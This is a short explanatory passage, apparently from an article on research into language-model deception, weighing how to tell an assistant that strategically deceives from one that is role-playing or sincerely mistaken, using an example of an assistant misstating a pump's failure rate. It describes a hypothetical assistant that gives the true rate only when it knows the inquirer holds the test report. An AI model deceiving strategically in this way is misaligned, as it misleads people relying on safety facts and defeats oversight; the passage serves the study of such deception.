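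- The model may be playing a part. Researchers often use a fictional scenario to get a model to deceive, and it may treat the scenario as a request for acting.
- The scenario may change what the model believes. An assistant whose instructions give the failure rate as 1 in 500 may repeat the figure sincerely.

Researchers could look only for statements that the model believes to be false, read its written reasoning, train a model to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider these approaches valuable but insufficient on their own. For example, a model trained to deceive may have learned a reflex rather than a strategy.

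This matters less for paraphrasing, because the paraphraser receives the same text whatever produced it. It matters a great deal for inquiry, because the result depends on how the assistant answers questions. An assistant that is only acting might admit the truth as soon as the inquirer asks, which would make inquiry seem more effective than it is. One that sincerely believes a false figure might willingly hand over the document that disproves it.

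Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend changing the situation slightly and observing the model's response. In the pump example, researchers could tell the assistant in half of the runs that the inquirer has the test report. An assistant that repeats "1 in 500" regardless may be following a reflex or making a sincere mistake. One that gives the true rate only when told about the report is more likely to be deceiving strategically, and would make a much better test of inquiry.
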